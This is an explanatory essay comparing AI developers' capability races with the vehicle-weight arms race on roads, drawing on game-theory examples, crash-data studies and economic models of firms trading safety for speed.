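# AI capability races and the risk they impose on others, compared with the vehicle-weight arms race

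## How a choice that protects one party can endangers everyone else

In an arms race, each party's best reply to a rival's build-up is to build up too, though all would prefer that none did. The term comes from military rivalry, but since the early 2000s economists have also applied it to private cars, because a heavier car tends to protect the people inside it and endanger the people it hits. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) may be in a similar position, because each gains from more capable systems while part of the danger falls on other people. Remedies designed for roads may be worth trying on AI if the two cases match closely, but could mislead if they match only loosely.

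*The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (White, 2002) separates two effects of heavy vehicles on safety. The internal benefit is the protection or profit that the chooser keeps, such as a pickup buyer's better chance of surviving a crash. The external risk is the danger that the choice imposes on others, here pedestrians, cyclists and the occupants of lighter cars. The external risk can be much larger than the internal benefit. In the journal version of the study (White, 2004), other people suffer at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes for each one that the occupants of large vehicles avoid.

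Putting others at risk leads to an arms race only if it gives them a reason to make the same choice. A heavy car gives other drivers a reason to buy one because it would help protect them from heavy cars. A factory that pollutes a river, by contrast, harms the people downstream without giving them any reason to build factories of their own.

### Two drivers

Two drivers, A and B, share a road, and each chooses a light or a heavy car. The numbers below are illustrative and show each driver's expected crash costs, so lower is better.

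| | B drives a light car | B drives a heavy car |
|---|---|---|
| A drives a light car | A pays 4, B pays 4 | A pays 7, B pays 3 |
| A drives a heavy car | A pays 3, B pays 7 | A pays 5, B pays 5 |

If B has a light car, A loses 4 in a light car and 3 in a heavy one. If B has a heavy car, A loses 7 in a light car and 5 in a heavy one. A does better in a heavy car either way, and the same is true for B. Both therefore buy heavy cars and lose 5 each, although they would have lost 4 each if both had bought light cars.

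The only equilibrium here is for both drivers to buy heavy cars, because that is the only pair of choices from which neither driver gains by changing alone. A driver who went back to a light car alone would face a loss of 7 instead of 5. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which escalating is each side's best choice whatever the other does, yet both sides prefer that neither escalate. Promises do not help much, because even if A fully believes that B will buy a light car, A's loss is still 1 lower with a heavy one.

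Neither driver counts the harm to the other. When A switches to a heavy car while B stays in a light one, A saves 1 and B loses 3. A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou, equals the harm a choice does to others, which here is 3. Any fee above 2 would reverse the choice. With a fee of 2.5, if B drives a light car, a heavy car costs A 5.5 and a light one costs 4. If B drives a heavy car, a heavy car costs A 7.5 and a light one costs 7. The light car is now the better choice in both cases, so both drivers buy one and nobody pays the fee.

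With a smaller fee of 1.5, the heavy car costs 4.5 against a light car and 6.5 against a heavy one, while the light car still costs 4 and 7. Each driver now does best by matching the other, whether in restraint or in escalation. A game with this structure is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. The game has two equilibria, one with two light cars and one with two heavy ones, and the outcome depends on what each driver expects the other to choose. A believable promise to choose a light car, which was of little use in the prisoner's dilemma, can now be enough to lead both drivers to choose one.

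Some concern for the other driver has the same effect as a small fee. Suppose each driver counts the other's costs half as much as their own. A driver's total cost is then 6 in a light car and 6.5 in a heavy one if the other car is light, and 8.5 and 7.5 if the other car is heavy. The result is again a stag hunt. To draw on this kind of concern, Tay (2000) proposed in *The Prisoners' Dilemma* that crash-test results put more emphasis on the likelihood of killing someone else. In an earlier survey, Tay found that college students in New Zealand worried more about injuring or killing others than about being hurt themselves.

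The example depends heavily on the cost of 5 for two heavy cars. If that figure were 3.5, each driver would still choose a heavy car, but neither would regret the result. White's own illustration resembles this second case. A crash costs $10 between two heavy vehicles, $15 between two light ones and $25 between one of each. In a town with ten crashes a year, the total is $150 when every vehicle is light, rises to $190 when 40 percent are heavy, and falls to $100 when all are. The harm comes from mixing heavy and light vehicles, and some of it would remain on a real road even if every vehicle were heavy because, as White points out, pedestrians and cyclists are in effect ultra-light vehicles.

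Tay's figures weakly support the opposite conclusion. Using a study of fatal crashes in Australia, Tay gives each driver a relative fatality risk of 0.8 when two small cars collide head-on and 1.0 when two four-wheel drives do. When a small car hits a four-wheel drive, the small car's driver has a risk of 17.0 and the other driver 0.06. If drivers choose vehicles to minimize these risks, they face a prisoner's dilemma. However, the sample of 260 crashes included only one between two four-wheel drives. Also, the two risks in every mixed pairing multiply to about one, as they would if each were one driver's risk divided by the other's in the same crash. Such ratios measure how unequal the risks in a crash are, so they can't be used to tell whether two small cars are safer than two large ones.

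### Two AI developers

Two AI developers face the same choice as the drivers, with capability in place of weight. Each either holds back or pushes the capability frontier, the level of the most capable AI system in existence. If both hold back, each expects a loss of 4. A developer that pushes ahead alone shares in any disaster but wins customers from its rival, so its expected loss falls to 3. The rival loses those customers, faces the same disaster and expects to lose 7. If both push ahead, neither gains on the other, the danger is greater, and each expects to lose 5. As with the cars, pushing ahead is each developer's best choice, both end up worse off than if both had held back, and a charge above 2 on pushing ahead would reverse the choice.

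The table omits bystanders in both versions. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the term "hazard externality" for the fact that each AI company bears only part of the risk its speed adds. Gan also calculates the pace that would suit all the companies jointly, but counts only their own stakes. A pace that every developer agreed on could therefore still be wrong for the public.

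Comparing AI capability to vehicle weight assumes that capability benefits its owner, that it harms others, and that developers want more of it when a rival gains. None of these assumptions is certain, and the reasons for doubt differ in kind.

Formal models usually assume that capability benefits its owner. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that AI is clearly an arms race, because going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer. People can compete hard for a prize that is not worth having. If Grace is right, the table's figure of 3 for pushing ahead alone is too low. If the true figure is above 4, the best reply to a rival that holds back is to hold back too, even without a fee. But developers would have to know this, and they have nothing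 like the crash records that car buyers can consult.

Developers may also have a motive that car buyers lack. An essay in Time describes the worry that if a safer company pauses, a more reckless one may end up controlling the future. People who buy a heavy car to protect their family do not usually believe that it makes other drivers safer.

There is better evidence that AI can harm people who had no say in building it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, but notes that there is limited systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Much of this harm depends on a user misusing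 the system, whereas a car's mass does its damage directly.

A large enough AI disaster would also hit the developer that caused it, so the developer bears part of the risk, which can change its incentives. In *Racing to Ruin*, when risk is low relative to the profit from further development, a firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma if both firms would still rather stop together. When risk is high, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops, as in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. When asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused, he answered "I think so." His answer fits a stag hunt, but it also fits a prisoner's dilemma, where a player would welcome a joint pause and then be tempted to break it.

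AI capability also differs from vehicle weight in that it is useful even when everyone has it. *Large Cars are a Positional Good* (Pedestrian Observations, 2025) argues that a large car benefits its owner only by shifting crash risk onto other road users. On that view, weight helps an owner only if their car is heavier than others. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an equal advance by both firms raises both firms' profits as long as no disaster happens. Joint escalation can therefore leave AI developers worse off only if the added danger outweighs the added profit, and the size of that danger is disputed.

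The drivers' table satisfies the remaining assumption, that a rival's gains raise the wish to have more. Choosing a heavy car saves a driver 1 against a light car and 2 against a heavy one. In a large fleet where drivers meet at random and a share *h* of the cars is heavy, a light car costs 4 + 3*h* on average and a heavy one 3 + 2*h*. The heavy car's advantage is therefore 1 + *h*, which grows as the share of heavy cars rises. A prisoner's dilemma requires only that escalating be the better choice whether or not the rival escalates, but a self-reinforcing race also requires this growing advantage.

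The support is weaker for AI. *Racing to Ruin* assumes only that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage by which a firm's own progress raises its profit. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a rival's advance lowers a firm's profit but doesn't change the percentage gain from the firm's next step. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence for the effect in its title, but an idealised game is fairly different from a company deciding how to spend its computing budget.

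### Where the comparison comes from

The road literature and the AI literature arrived at these ideas separately. Tay presented the prisoner's dilemma of small cars and four-wheel drives at a road safety conference in Brisbane in 2000 and published a journal version, *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Vehicle Safety Some Policy Implications*, in 2002. White's working paper, with "arms race" in its title, came out the same year. By the end of the decade the phrase was familiar enough for Li (2009), in *Traffic Safety and Vehicle Choice*, to treat it as an existing description of the light-truck market and measure its effects.

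Formal work on AI races builds mainly on models of patent races, in which firms spend on research to reach an invention before their rivals. Gan says this explicitly, and both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers trace the same history. Models from around 1980 related market structure to the speed of research, with each firm deciding once how much to invest. Later models let firms watch each other's progress and respond, so a firm that was behind might leap ahead or give up. The AI models add a disaster that research itself can cause and that all the firms share, though not every model of an AI race includes one. In *To regulate or not* (2019), which comes from the study of social dynamics, the unsafe developer moves faster but may suffer a setback and lose its gains, so the risk falls on that developer.

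Direct comparisons between AI and vehicle weight are rare. The reviews of earlier work in Gan's paper and Fudenberg and Koh's two papers cover patent races, contests between firms and the economics of existential risk, but include no research on vehicles. These different origins affect what researchers in each field study. A patent race has a finish line and a prize, so models of it are good at explaining speed. The firms that lose are worse off because they lost, and the invention does not injure the public. Research on vehicle weight mainly measures harm to people other than the buyer, and there is no finish line because a fleet can keep getting heavier as long as buyers see an advantage in it.

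## What crash data show about heavier vehicles

The numbers in the drivers' table were invented. White was the first to use records of individual crashes to estimate how the mix of vehicles affects safety. Earlier researchers had mostly used state or national totals. Seat belts and airbags were spreading in the same years as heavy vehicles, so researchers who use totals can easily attribute lives saved by seat belts to the vehicles.

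### Deaths inside and outside the vehicle

White's 2002 working paper uses a national sample of police-reported crashes from 1995 to 1999. It covers more than 130,000 two-vehicle crashes involving a car, about 56,000 involving a light truck (here a pickup or van) and about 15,000 involving a sport utility vehicle (SUV), as well as crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. The sample doesn't record weight, so White uses vehicle type as a proxy. She uses logit regressions to estimate how the odds that someone in a given vehicle died depend on the type of vehicle it collided with. The regressions also account for speeding, weather, darkness, the type of road, seat belts and the drivers' ages.

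White then calculated the yearly effect of replacing every light truck in the United States with a car. There would be 3,695 fewer crashes that killed someone outside the truck. Of these, 1,445 would have killed people in cars, 25 would have killed people in SUVs, and 2,225 would have killed pedestrians or cyclists. Former light-truck occupants would lose some protection and have 1,435 more fatal crashes, so the ratio of external to internal effects is 2.6 to 1. The same calculation for SUVs gives 796 fewer fatal crashes for others and 1,819 more for former SUV occupants. That ratio is 0.44 to 1, which would mean that SUVs prevent more fatal crashes than they cause.

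The SUV result is not reliable. Only 16 of the two-vehicle crashes in the sample killed anyone in an SUV. The calculation also seems to use the wrong number of crashes. White estimates that switching to cars would raise SUV occupants' probability of dying in a two-vehicle crash by 0.00044, and multiplies this by 4,167,000 crashes a year involving SUVs. Elsewhere the paper puts the number of such crashes at 580,000. With that number, the switch would cause only about 230 more fatal crashes for SUV occupants, and the ratio would be about 3.5 to 1. The same correction raises the ratio for light trucks to about 5.8 to 1 and reverses White's finding that light trucks prevent more serious-injury crashes than they cause.

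White's pedestrian figures, however, look too high. White attributes more than half of all pedestrian and cyclist deaths to SUVs and light trucks. But these vehicles were involved in only a quarter of crashes with pedestrians and cyclists and roughly doubled the risk of death, so the added risk would account for about a fifth of the deaths.

The 2004 journal version, which gives a ratio of at least 4.3 to 1, is a better guide. White also estimates in it that for every million light trucks that replace cars, 34 to 93 more car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists die each year. In this version, "light trucks" includes SUVs, as it does in most later research.

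### Heavy vehicles or dangerous drivers

People who choose heavy vehicles may drive differently from people who choose light ones. If pickup owners tend to be aggressive drivers, their driving causes some of the deaths in the cars they hit, and those deaths would still happen if they switched to small cars. Taxing or redesigning heavy vehicles would then save fewer lives than we would expect from White's numbers.

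Anderson and Auffhammer (2011), in *Pounds that Kill*, obtained the records of all police-reported crashes in eight states, for various periods between 1989 and 2005, and used vehicle identification numbers to look up each vehicle's weight. The records include 4.8 million vehicles in two-vehicle collisions, of which 2.8 million have all the information needed for the main estimate. They estimate that an extra 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg) in one vehicle raises the chance of a death in the other by 0.11 percentage points, which is 47 percent of the average risk. In the published version, also titled *Pounds That Kill*, Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) put the increase at 40 to 50 percent.

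These estimates cover only vehicles that have already collided, so they could be biased if owners of heavy vehicles have worse crashes for reasons other than weight, but not if they just crash more often. Anderson and Auffhammer checked for this bias in three ways.

The first test used collisions between two vehicles of nearly equal weight. Suppose that weight did no harm and that aggressive drivers preferred heavy vehicles. A crash between two heavy vehicles would then usually involve two aggressive drivers, and the risk of death should rise by about 94 percent for every 1,000 pounds added to both. But when the two vehicles were within 200 pounds of each other, the risk fell by 2 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Heavier vehicles also did no better than lighter ones in government tests that crash vehicles into a concrete barrier, which imitates a collision with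 a vehicle of the same weight. This is evidence against the objection that heavy vehicles protect their occupants well enough to hide the effect of bad driving.

Another check compares vehicles of the same model. Manufacturers often add weight when they redesign a model. The Honda Civic, for example, gained 457 pounds between 1989 and 2005. If similar people buy a model before and after a redesign, a change in the harm it does is probably due to the vehicle rather than its drivers. In this comparison, an extra 1,000 pounds raised the risk in the other vehicle by 58 percent. The ordinary method gave 47 percent for the same crashes.

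The remaining check uses passenger weight as what economists call an instrument. Each additional passenger adds about 164 pounds, including clothes and belongings, whatever kind of vehicle the driver chose. Passenger weight raised the risk in the other vehicle by 46 percent per 1,000 pounds, almost the same as the effect of the vehicle's own weight. People may drive differently with passengers, but there is no obvious reason why that would produce the same error as aggressive drivers choosing heavy vehicles, so the close agreement makes both estimates more believable.

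The three checks are strong evidence that weight itself causes deaths in other vehicles. The evidence on vehicle design is weaker. A collision with a light truck was more likely to kill someone in the other vehicle than a collision with a car of the same weight. The difference was 40 percent of the average risk. Stiff frames and high front ends could explain this, but the three checks don't apply to vehicle design, and Anderson and Auffhammer accept that driving style may be part of the reason.

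The effect of weight may have shrunk since then. In *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, Duong and Scott (2025) studied two-car collisions in Texas involving vehicles from model years 2015 to 2019. They found that an extra 1,000 pounds in the opposing vehicle raised the risk of a death by 31 percent, and they suggest that newer, safer vehicles may explain the lower figure.

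### Where extra weight stops protecting

When two vehicles collide, the heavier one pushes the lighter one backwards. *Vehicle size and weight*, by Monfort, a statistician at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), explains that this puts less force on the heavier vehicle's occupants and more on the lighter vehicle's. In 2019 the institute, a nonprofit founded by American insurers, crashed a small Kia and a Toyota minicar into larger vehicles from the same makers. Both small cars did poorly, despite good ratings in the institute's standard tests.

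This advantage has a limit, however. *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (IIHS, 2025) examined two-vehicle crashes in 2011–16 and 2017–22 between cars, SUVs and pickups that were one to four years old. It measured driver deaths per million registered vehicle years, where a vehicle year is one vehicle registered for one year. The average vehicle weighed 4,000 pounds. The table shows how death rates changed with each additional 500 pounds.

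| Vehicle | Deaths of its own drivers | Deaths of drivers in cars it crashes with |
|---|---|---|
| Car under 4,000 pounds | 17 fewer | less than 1 more |
| SUV under 4,000 pounds | 13 fewer | 1 more |
| Pickup under 4,000 pounds | less than 1 fewer | 4 more |
| Car over 4,000 pounds | 2 more | 2 more |
| SUV over 4,000 pounds | less than 1 more | 2 more |
| Pickup over 4,000 pounds | less than 1 fewer | 7 more |

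Someone who moves from a light, 3,000-pound car to a 3,500-pound one becomes much safer and barely increases the danger to anyone else. Adding weight to a heavy pickup, however, does little except harm other people. By 2017–22, 97 percent of late-model pickups were over 4,000 pounds.

The heaviest vehicles don't fit the prisoner's dilemma very well either. In that game, each driver is safer in the heavier vehicle, but someone who buys a very heavy pickup for safety is mostly mistaken. Grace similarly suggests that going fast on AI may not be good even for a selfish developer. Better information alone might change the minds of buyers who care mainly about their own safety, but it would not affect those who want a large pickup for other reasons.

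The institute's results are hard to reconcile with one part of Anderson and Auffhammer's. In the eight-state data, adding 500 pounds to a light vehicle increased the harm to the other vehicle about as much as adding 500 pounds to a heavy one. Part of the difference may come from how the two studies measure risk. A death rate per registered vehicle depends on how far and how carefully people drive, as well as on what happens in a crash. The vehicles also changed. Manufacturers redesigned the front ends of SUVs and pickups, which made them less dangerous to people in cars, and better airbags reduced the advantage of being in a large vehicle.

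Other evidence also suggests that the heaviest vehicles cause most of the problem. An analysis by The Economist, which SSTI summarized in *The scramble for larger vehicles is putting more Americans’ lives in danger* (2024), found that for each life the heaviest 1 percent of SUVs and trucks save, more than a dozen people die in other vehicles. If the heaviest tenth of vehicles were lighter, deaths in multi-car crashes could fall by 12 percent. Monfort cites government research from 2012 which found that making only the heaviest vehicles lighter would not increase deaths, but taking 100 pounds off every vehicle would increase deaths in crashes involving cars under 3,106 pounds by 1.6 percent.

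### People on foot

Pedestrian deaths in the United States rose from about 4,300 in 2010 to 7,400 in 2021, and by 2021 light trucks made up 78 percent of new passenger vehicles. Pedestrians can't protect themselves by joining the vehicle-weight arms race. Most of the people whom AI could harm are in a similar position, because they can't build a frontier system of their own.

A vehicle's weight probably matters little to a pedestrian it hits, because even a small car is so much heavier than a person. *The Effect of Front-end Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk* (Tyndall, 2024) illustrates this with an idealized collision in which nothing crumples. If a 2,000 kg object moving at 45 miles per hour hits a 70 kg one, the lighter object flies off at 87 miles per hour. If the heavier object weighs 3,000 kg, that speed rises only to 88.

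For pedestrians, the shape of the front end matters more than the vehicle's weight. A low bonnet usually hits an adult's legs, and the person rolls onto the bonnet. A tall, blunt front hits an adult's pelvis or a child's chest and is more likely to throw the person forward into the road, according to a study quoted in Autocar's *Blunt SUVs significantly more likely cause pedestrian deaths*.

Tyndall measured the effect by combining American crash reports from 2016 to 2021 with vehicle dimensions published by the Canadian government. The sample contains 3,375 crashes, each involving one vehicle and one pedestrian. A front end 10 cm taller was associated with a 22 percent higher risk of death for the pedestrian, after allowing for the vehicle's speed and other circumstances. Height made a difference even among vehicles of the same class.

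The main weakness of Tyndall's analysis is missing data. Tyndall began with 13,783 crashes but dropped most of them, often because nobody had recorded the vehicle's speed. Police seem to fill in reports more carefully after a death, since 9.1 percent of the pedestrians in the final sample died, compared with 6.7 percent in the full one. But *The association between passenger-vehicle front-end profiles and pedestrian injury severity*, which used measurements from profile photographs instead, reached a similar result. It found that vehicles with tall front ends were about 45 percent more likely to kill a pedestrian than those with low, sloping ones.

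Tyndall estimates that limiting front ends to 1.25 metres would prevent 509 pedestrian deaths a year. Tyndall had earlier estimated that replacing every light truck with a car would have prevented 460 deaths in 2019. These figures are far below the roughly 2,800 fatal pedestrian and cyclist crashes in White's working paper, and are more believable. They are also small compared with the increase of about 3,100 in annual deaths since 2010, so most of that increase probably has other causes.

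### Lives or money

Whether the race between drivers costs lives overall depends largely on what happens when two heavy vehicles collide. White's imaginary town shows why. It has 1,000 vehicles, each with a 2 percent chance of a crash in a given year, and every crash involves two vehicles, so there are ten crashes a year. Let *h* be the share of vehicles that are heavy. If vehicles meet at random, a share *h*² of crashes involves two heavy vehicles, (1 − *h*)² involves two light ones, and 2*h*(1 − *h*) involves one of each. At White's costs of $10, $15 and $25 per crash, the yearly total is

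10 × [10*h*² + 15(1 − *h*)² + 25 × 2*h*(1 − *h*)] = 150 + 200*h* − 250*h*².

The total peaks when 40 percent of vehicles are heavy and returns to its starting level of $150 at 80 percent. The town is safer than when it began only above 80 percent, so a town halfway through the change would have a reason to finish it. Trucks of all kinds already made up 37 percent of registered American vehicles in 1998, so on these numbers the United States might by now be past the worst point, in which case each additional heavy vehicle would make the roads safer.

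White chose the numbers to illustrate the argument, and the result depends on the assumption that a crash between two heavy vehicles costs a third less than one between two light ones. Anderson and Auffhammer's data do not support this assumption, since weight made almost no difference to the risk of death in collisions between vehicles of equal weight. If both kinds of crash cost $15, the total becomes 150 + 200*h* − 200*h*². It peaks at $200 when half the vehicles are heavy and returns to $150 when all of them are. The town is then as safe as it was at the start, but it has paid for heavier vehicles and the fuel to run them.

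Even in mixed crashes, heavier vehicles may add fewer deaths than White assumed. When Anderson and Auffhammer controlled for drivers' ages and seat belt use, an extra 1,000 pounds in a vehicle raised the chance of a death in the other vehicle by 0.10 percentage points and lowered the chance of a death in its own by the same amount. On those estimates, weight shifts deaths from one vehicle to the other without changing the total much. They therefore remark that the main cost of the race is the money spent on larger vehicles, and that the number of deaths may hardly change. They compare the race to a stadium where everyone stands up and is less comfortable without getting a better view.

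This would still be a prisoner's dilemma. Two drivers who both bought heavy vehicles would face the same risks as before and have higher bills, but neither could safely go back to a light vehicle alone. The argument doesn't cover pedestrians, who gain nothing from a driver's extra protection. It also fails for the heavy pickups in the institute's figures, where less than one life is saved for every seven additional deaths in other vehicles.

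It would also take a long time for everyone to have a heavy vehicle. Duong and Scott agree that in the long run only relative weight affects deaths, but they estimate that new vehicles replace about 5.6 percent of the American fleet each year. As long as new vehicles keep getting heavier, people in older, lighter ones bear the extra risk. Those people often have less money, since a full-size SUV costs $72,000 on average, according to SSTI.

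### Whether buyers respond to one another

The crash data don't show whether people buy heavier vehicles because others have them, and Duong and Scott write that there is "very limited evidence" of this in practice. The effect is hard to identify because buyers who influence one another can also be responding to the same conditions. If people in one city buy large vehicles in the same year, they may be reacting to one another or all reacting to cheap petrol.

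There is reasonable evidence that people buy large vehicles for safety. Chance plays a large part in who dies in a serious crash, and a death makes the danger of driving more vivid to people who knew the victim. In *Pounds That Save*, Scott (2022) therefore looked at what households living near victims bought afterwards, and concluded that people choose larger vehicles to protect themselves. But someone can want a heavy vehicle for protection without knowing or caring whether other vehicles have become heavier.

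Some evidence also suggests that a heavy vehicle becomes more protective as other vehicles get heavier, which is a condition for a self-reinforcing race. In Duong and Scott's Texas data, the protection from an additional 1,000 pounds was about a third greater when the opposing vehicle was 1,000 pounds heavier than average. Anderson and Auffhammer similarly found that a heavy opposing vehicle was less dangerous to people in heavier vehicles. The Texas estimate could be inaccurate if people who choose heavy vehicles also have different kinds of crashes.

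It is less clear how strongly buyers act on this incentive. Li attributes about 12 percent of the new light trucks sold in 2006, and 204 deaths, to the arms race. If that is right, people bought the great majority of these trucks for other reasons. Li's estimates come from simulations with a demand model, so they depend on the model being right about why people buy light trucks.

Duong and Scott estimated indirectly how buyers respond to heavier vehicles, using the institute's Top Safety Pick award. The award doesn't account for the advantage of being heavier than the other vehicle, because the frontal tests use a fixed barrier. Its requirements change from year to year, so a model can gain or lose the award even if its test results stay the same. Using these changes and Texas registrations from 2014 to 2019, they found that the award raises a model's sales by about 11 percent. They then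 estimated that if the award also reflected a vehicle's weight relative to the average, a 100-pound rise in average weight would lead buyers to choose vehicles 7 pounds heavier.

A response of that size would not produce a runaway race. The first 100 pounds would lead to 7 more, and those 7 would lead to another half pound, so the total would settle at about 107.5. This figure is uncertain because the estimate behind it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate also describes the effect of a rating system that nobody uses. Duong and Scott point out that buyers may react more strongly to the vehicles they see around them.

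The comparison with roads may be least useful for judging how strongly AI companies respond to one another. Few car buyers know the average weight of other people's vehicles or whether it has gone up since their last purchase. An AI company has a handful of major rivals and can watch what they release, so it could respond strongly to them even if car buyers hardly respond to one another.

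## Models of AI companies choosing between speed and safety

An AI company can speed up when a rival is gaining on it by spending less time and money on safety. In 2016 Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early model of this choice, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. In the model, each company has a level of capability and can give up safety to improve its chance of finishing first. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its level of safety, and a disaster leaves every company with nothing. A company that cuts safety gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how bad a company considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. At the highest level, the company considers the two equally bad.

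The firms in this model choose only once. Later models include more detail on budgets, timing and the number of competitors, and give different results on whether extra competitors make a race more dangerous.

### Why more companies may spend less on safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while spending more on safety delays AGI but lowers the chance of "doom", their word for an existential catastrophe.

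In these models, splitting the same total resources among more, smaller companies speeds up the industry as a whole and raises the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe once it arrives. A company with no rivals has little reason to hurry beyond getting the benefits sooner. With rivals, speed also helps it win, so it moves part of its budget from safety to speed.

In the model, companies expect to gain from achieving AGI as long as there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. This can be rational. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a company if there is no catastrophe, that a catastrophe is worth −20 to it, and that whoever wins has a 40 percent chance of causing one. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Losing is worth −8, because the company gets no prize and faces the same chance of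 catastrophe. The company would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather be the winner. In an article by the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect the companies whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate".

The model could explain why some AI leaders call for stronger regulation while investing billions of dollars in development. A rule that binds everyone would let each company slow down without falling behind its rivals. This behaviour is only weak evidence for the model, however, because leaders might also call for regulation to look responsible or to burden smaller rivals.

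In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe depends on the number of companies. When there are few, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each company can spend on safety as well as speed. Above a critical number of companies, extra resources make AGI more dangerous, presumably because companies use them to avoid losing. A tax on AI resources could therefore backfire in an industry with few companies. They also find that a cautious public AI project can sometimes help.

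Drivers who buy a heavy car because others have one face a similar choice, but the car protects them in the kind of crash they fear. Winning the AGI race earns a company profits but does not protect it from a catastrophe, which the company itself may cause.

Dividing car ownership among many drivers has an effect similar to splitting an industry among companies. A taxi company that owned every car in town would bear the losses on both sides of each crash, so with the costs in the drivers' table, it would buy only light cars. Private drivers have no such reason for restraint, because each owns only one or two of the cars.

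### When an extra competitor makes the race safer

A year earlier, one of the same economists had reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, lets each of *N* players choose how loosely to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown level they cause a catastrophe. Player *i* chooses a looseness *x*ᵢ, and the loosest choice, *x*ₘₐₓ, causes a catastrophe with probability *F*(*x*ₘₐₓ). A catastrophe costs every player 1. If there is none, the players compete for a prize, which is worth *π*ᵢ to player *i*. The player's expected payoff is

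[1 − *F*(*x*ₘₐₓ)] × (*x*ᵢ^*α* / Σ*x*ⱼ^*α*) × *π*ᵢ − *F*(*x*ₘₐₓ).

The fraction in the middle is the player's chance of winning, and *α* measures how much a small technical lead improves it.

Polborn illustrates *π* with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, at first thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take any such risk, which corresponds to a *π* of zero. He later agreed to proceed if the chance was below about three in a million, which corresponds to a tiny but positive *π*.

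In equilibrium, all players choose equally loose restrictions, even if they value the prize differently. A player with tighter restrictions than another can gain power by loosening them to match, without adding danger, because the danger depends only on the loosest choice. The player who values the prize most therefore sets the level for everyone. If a small lead is nearly certain to decide the contest, all players drop their restrictions completely, even when the prize is trivial compared with the catastrophe. Dropping all restrictions is always an equilibrium, because one player's restrictions do not reduce the danger when the others have none.

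Polborn finds that extra players reduce recklessness and that two is the worst number, but the second result holds only if the prize is worth less than the loss from a catastrophe. The pressure to loosen restrictions is proportional to (*N* − 1)*π* / [*N*(*N* + *π*)], where *N* is the number of players and *π* is the prize relative to that loss. When *π* is 0.1, this expression equals 0.024 for two players, 0.022 for three and 0.009 for ten. When *π* is 5, it equals 0.36 for two players and 0.42 for three. It is natural to assume that *π* is below 1 if the catastrophe is extinction, but less so if it is a severe economic disruption, which Polborn also has in mind.

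Adding competitors has different effects in the two models, largely because the models differ in whose safety matters. Fudenberg and Koh describe the 2026 model as adding market structure to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's game, in which only the winner's safety matters. In Polborn's model, every player has a product in use, and the least careful player determines the danger.

In a simplified model, *n* equal companies win with chances proportional to their speed. If one of them goes 1 percent faster, its chance of winning rises by (1/*n*)(1 − 1/*n*) percentage points, which is 0.25 with two companies and 0.09 with ten. Going faster also makes its own system more dangerous. If only the winner's safety matters, the added danger counts only when that company wins, which happens a tenth of the time with ten companies. If the least careful company's safety matters, the added danger always counts.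 The table shows how much a company's chance of winning rises for each unit of danger it expects to add.

| Number of companies | Only the winner's safety matters | The least careful company's safety matters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Adding companies to a race makes speed more attractive if the risk depends only on the winner's safety, and less attractive if it depends on the least careful company's safety. Polborn's model makes the second assumption, which seems closer to an industry in which several companies release similar systems within months of one another and any of the systems could cause a disaster. The first assumption suits a race that ends when one company succeeds. Even in Polborn's model, though, a newcomer could make things worse if it valued the prize more than any company already in the race, because it would set a looser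 safety level for all of them.

Polborn's contest resembles a car crash in that the outcome depends on relative strength. But a driver who buys a light car makes the road a little safer for the people it might hit, even if other drivers keep heavy ones. In Polborn's race, caution reduces the danger only if the most reckless player is cautious too. The number of competitors also matters less on roads, because most crashes in which weight is an advantage involve two vehicles. A heavy car is therefore about as useful among a million drivers as among ten.

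### A disaster that hits winner and loser alike

Buyers of heavy cars can ignore the harm to others because they don't bear it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that AI developers can rationally ignore even a disaster that would destroy them.

Tan's model tracks two players over time, but a single decision illustrates its argument. Suppose that launching AGI costs *I* and is safe with probability *q*. If the launch is safe, the first player to launch wins a prize *V* and the other wins nothing. If it isn't, both players lose *D*. A player that launches first expects *qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*, while a player that waits as its rival launches expects −(1 − *q*)*D*. The difference is *qV* − *I*, so the size of *D* doesn't affect which of these options is better for the player.

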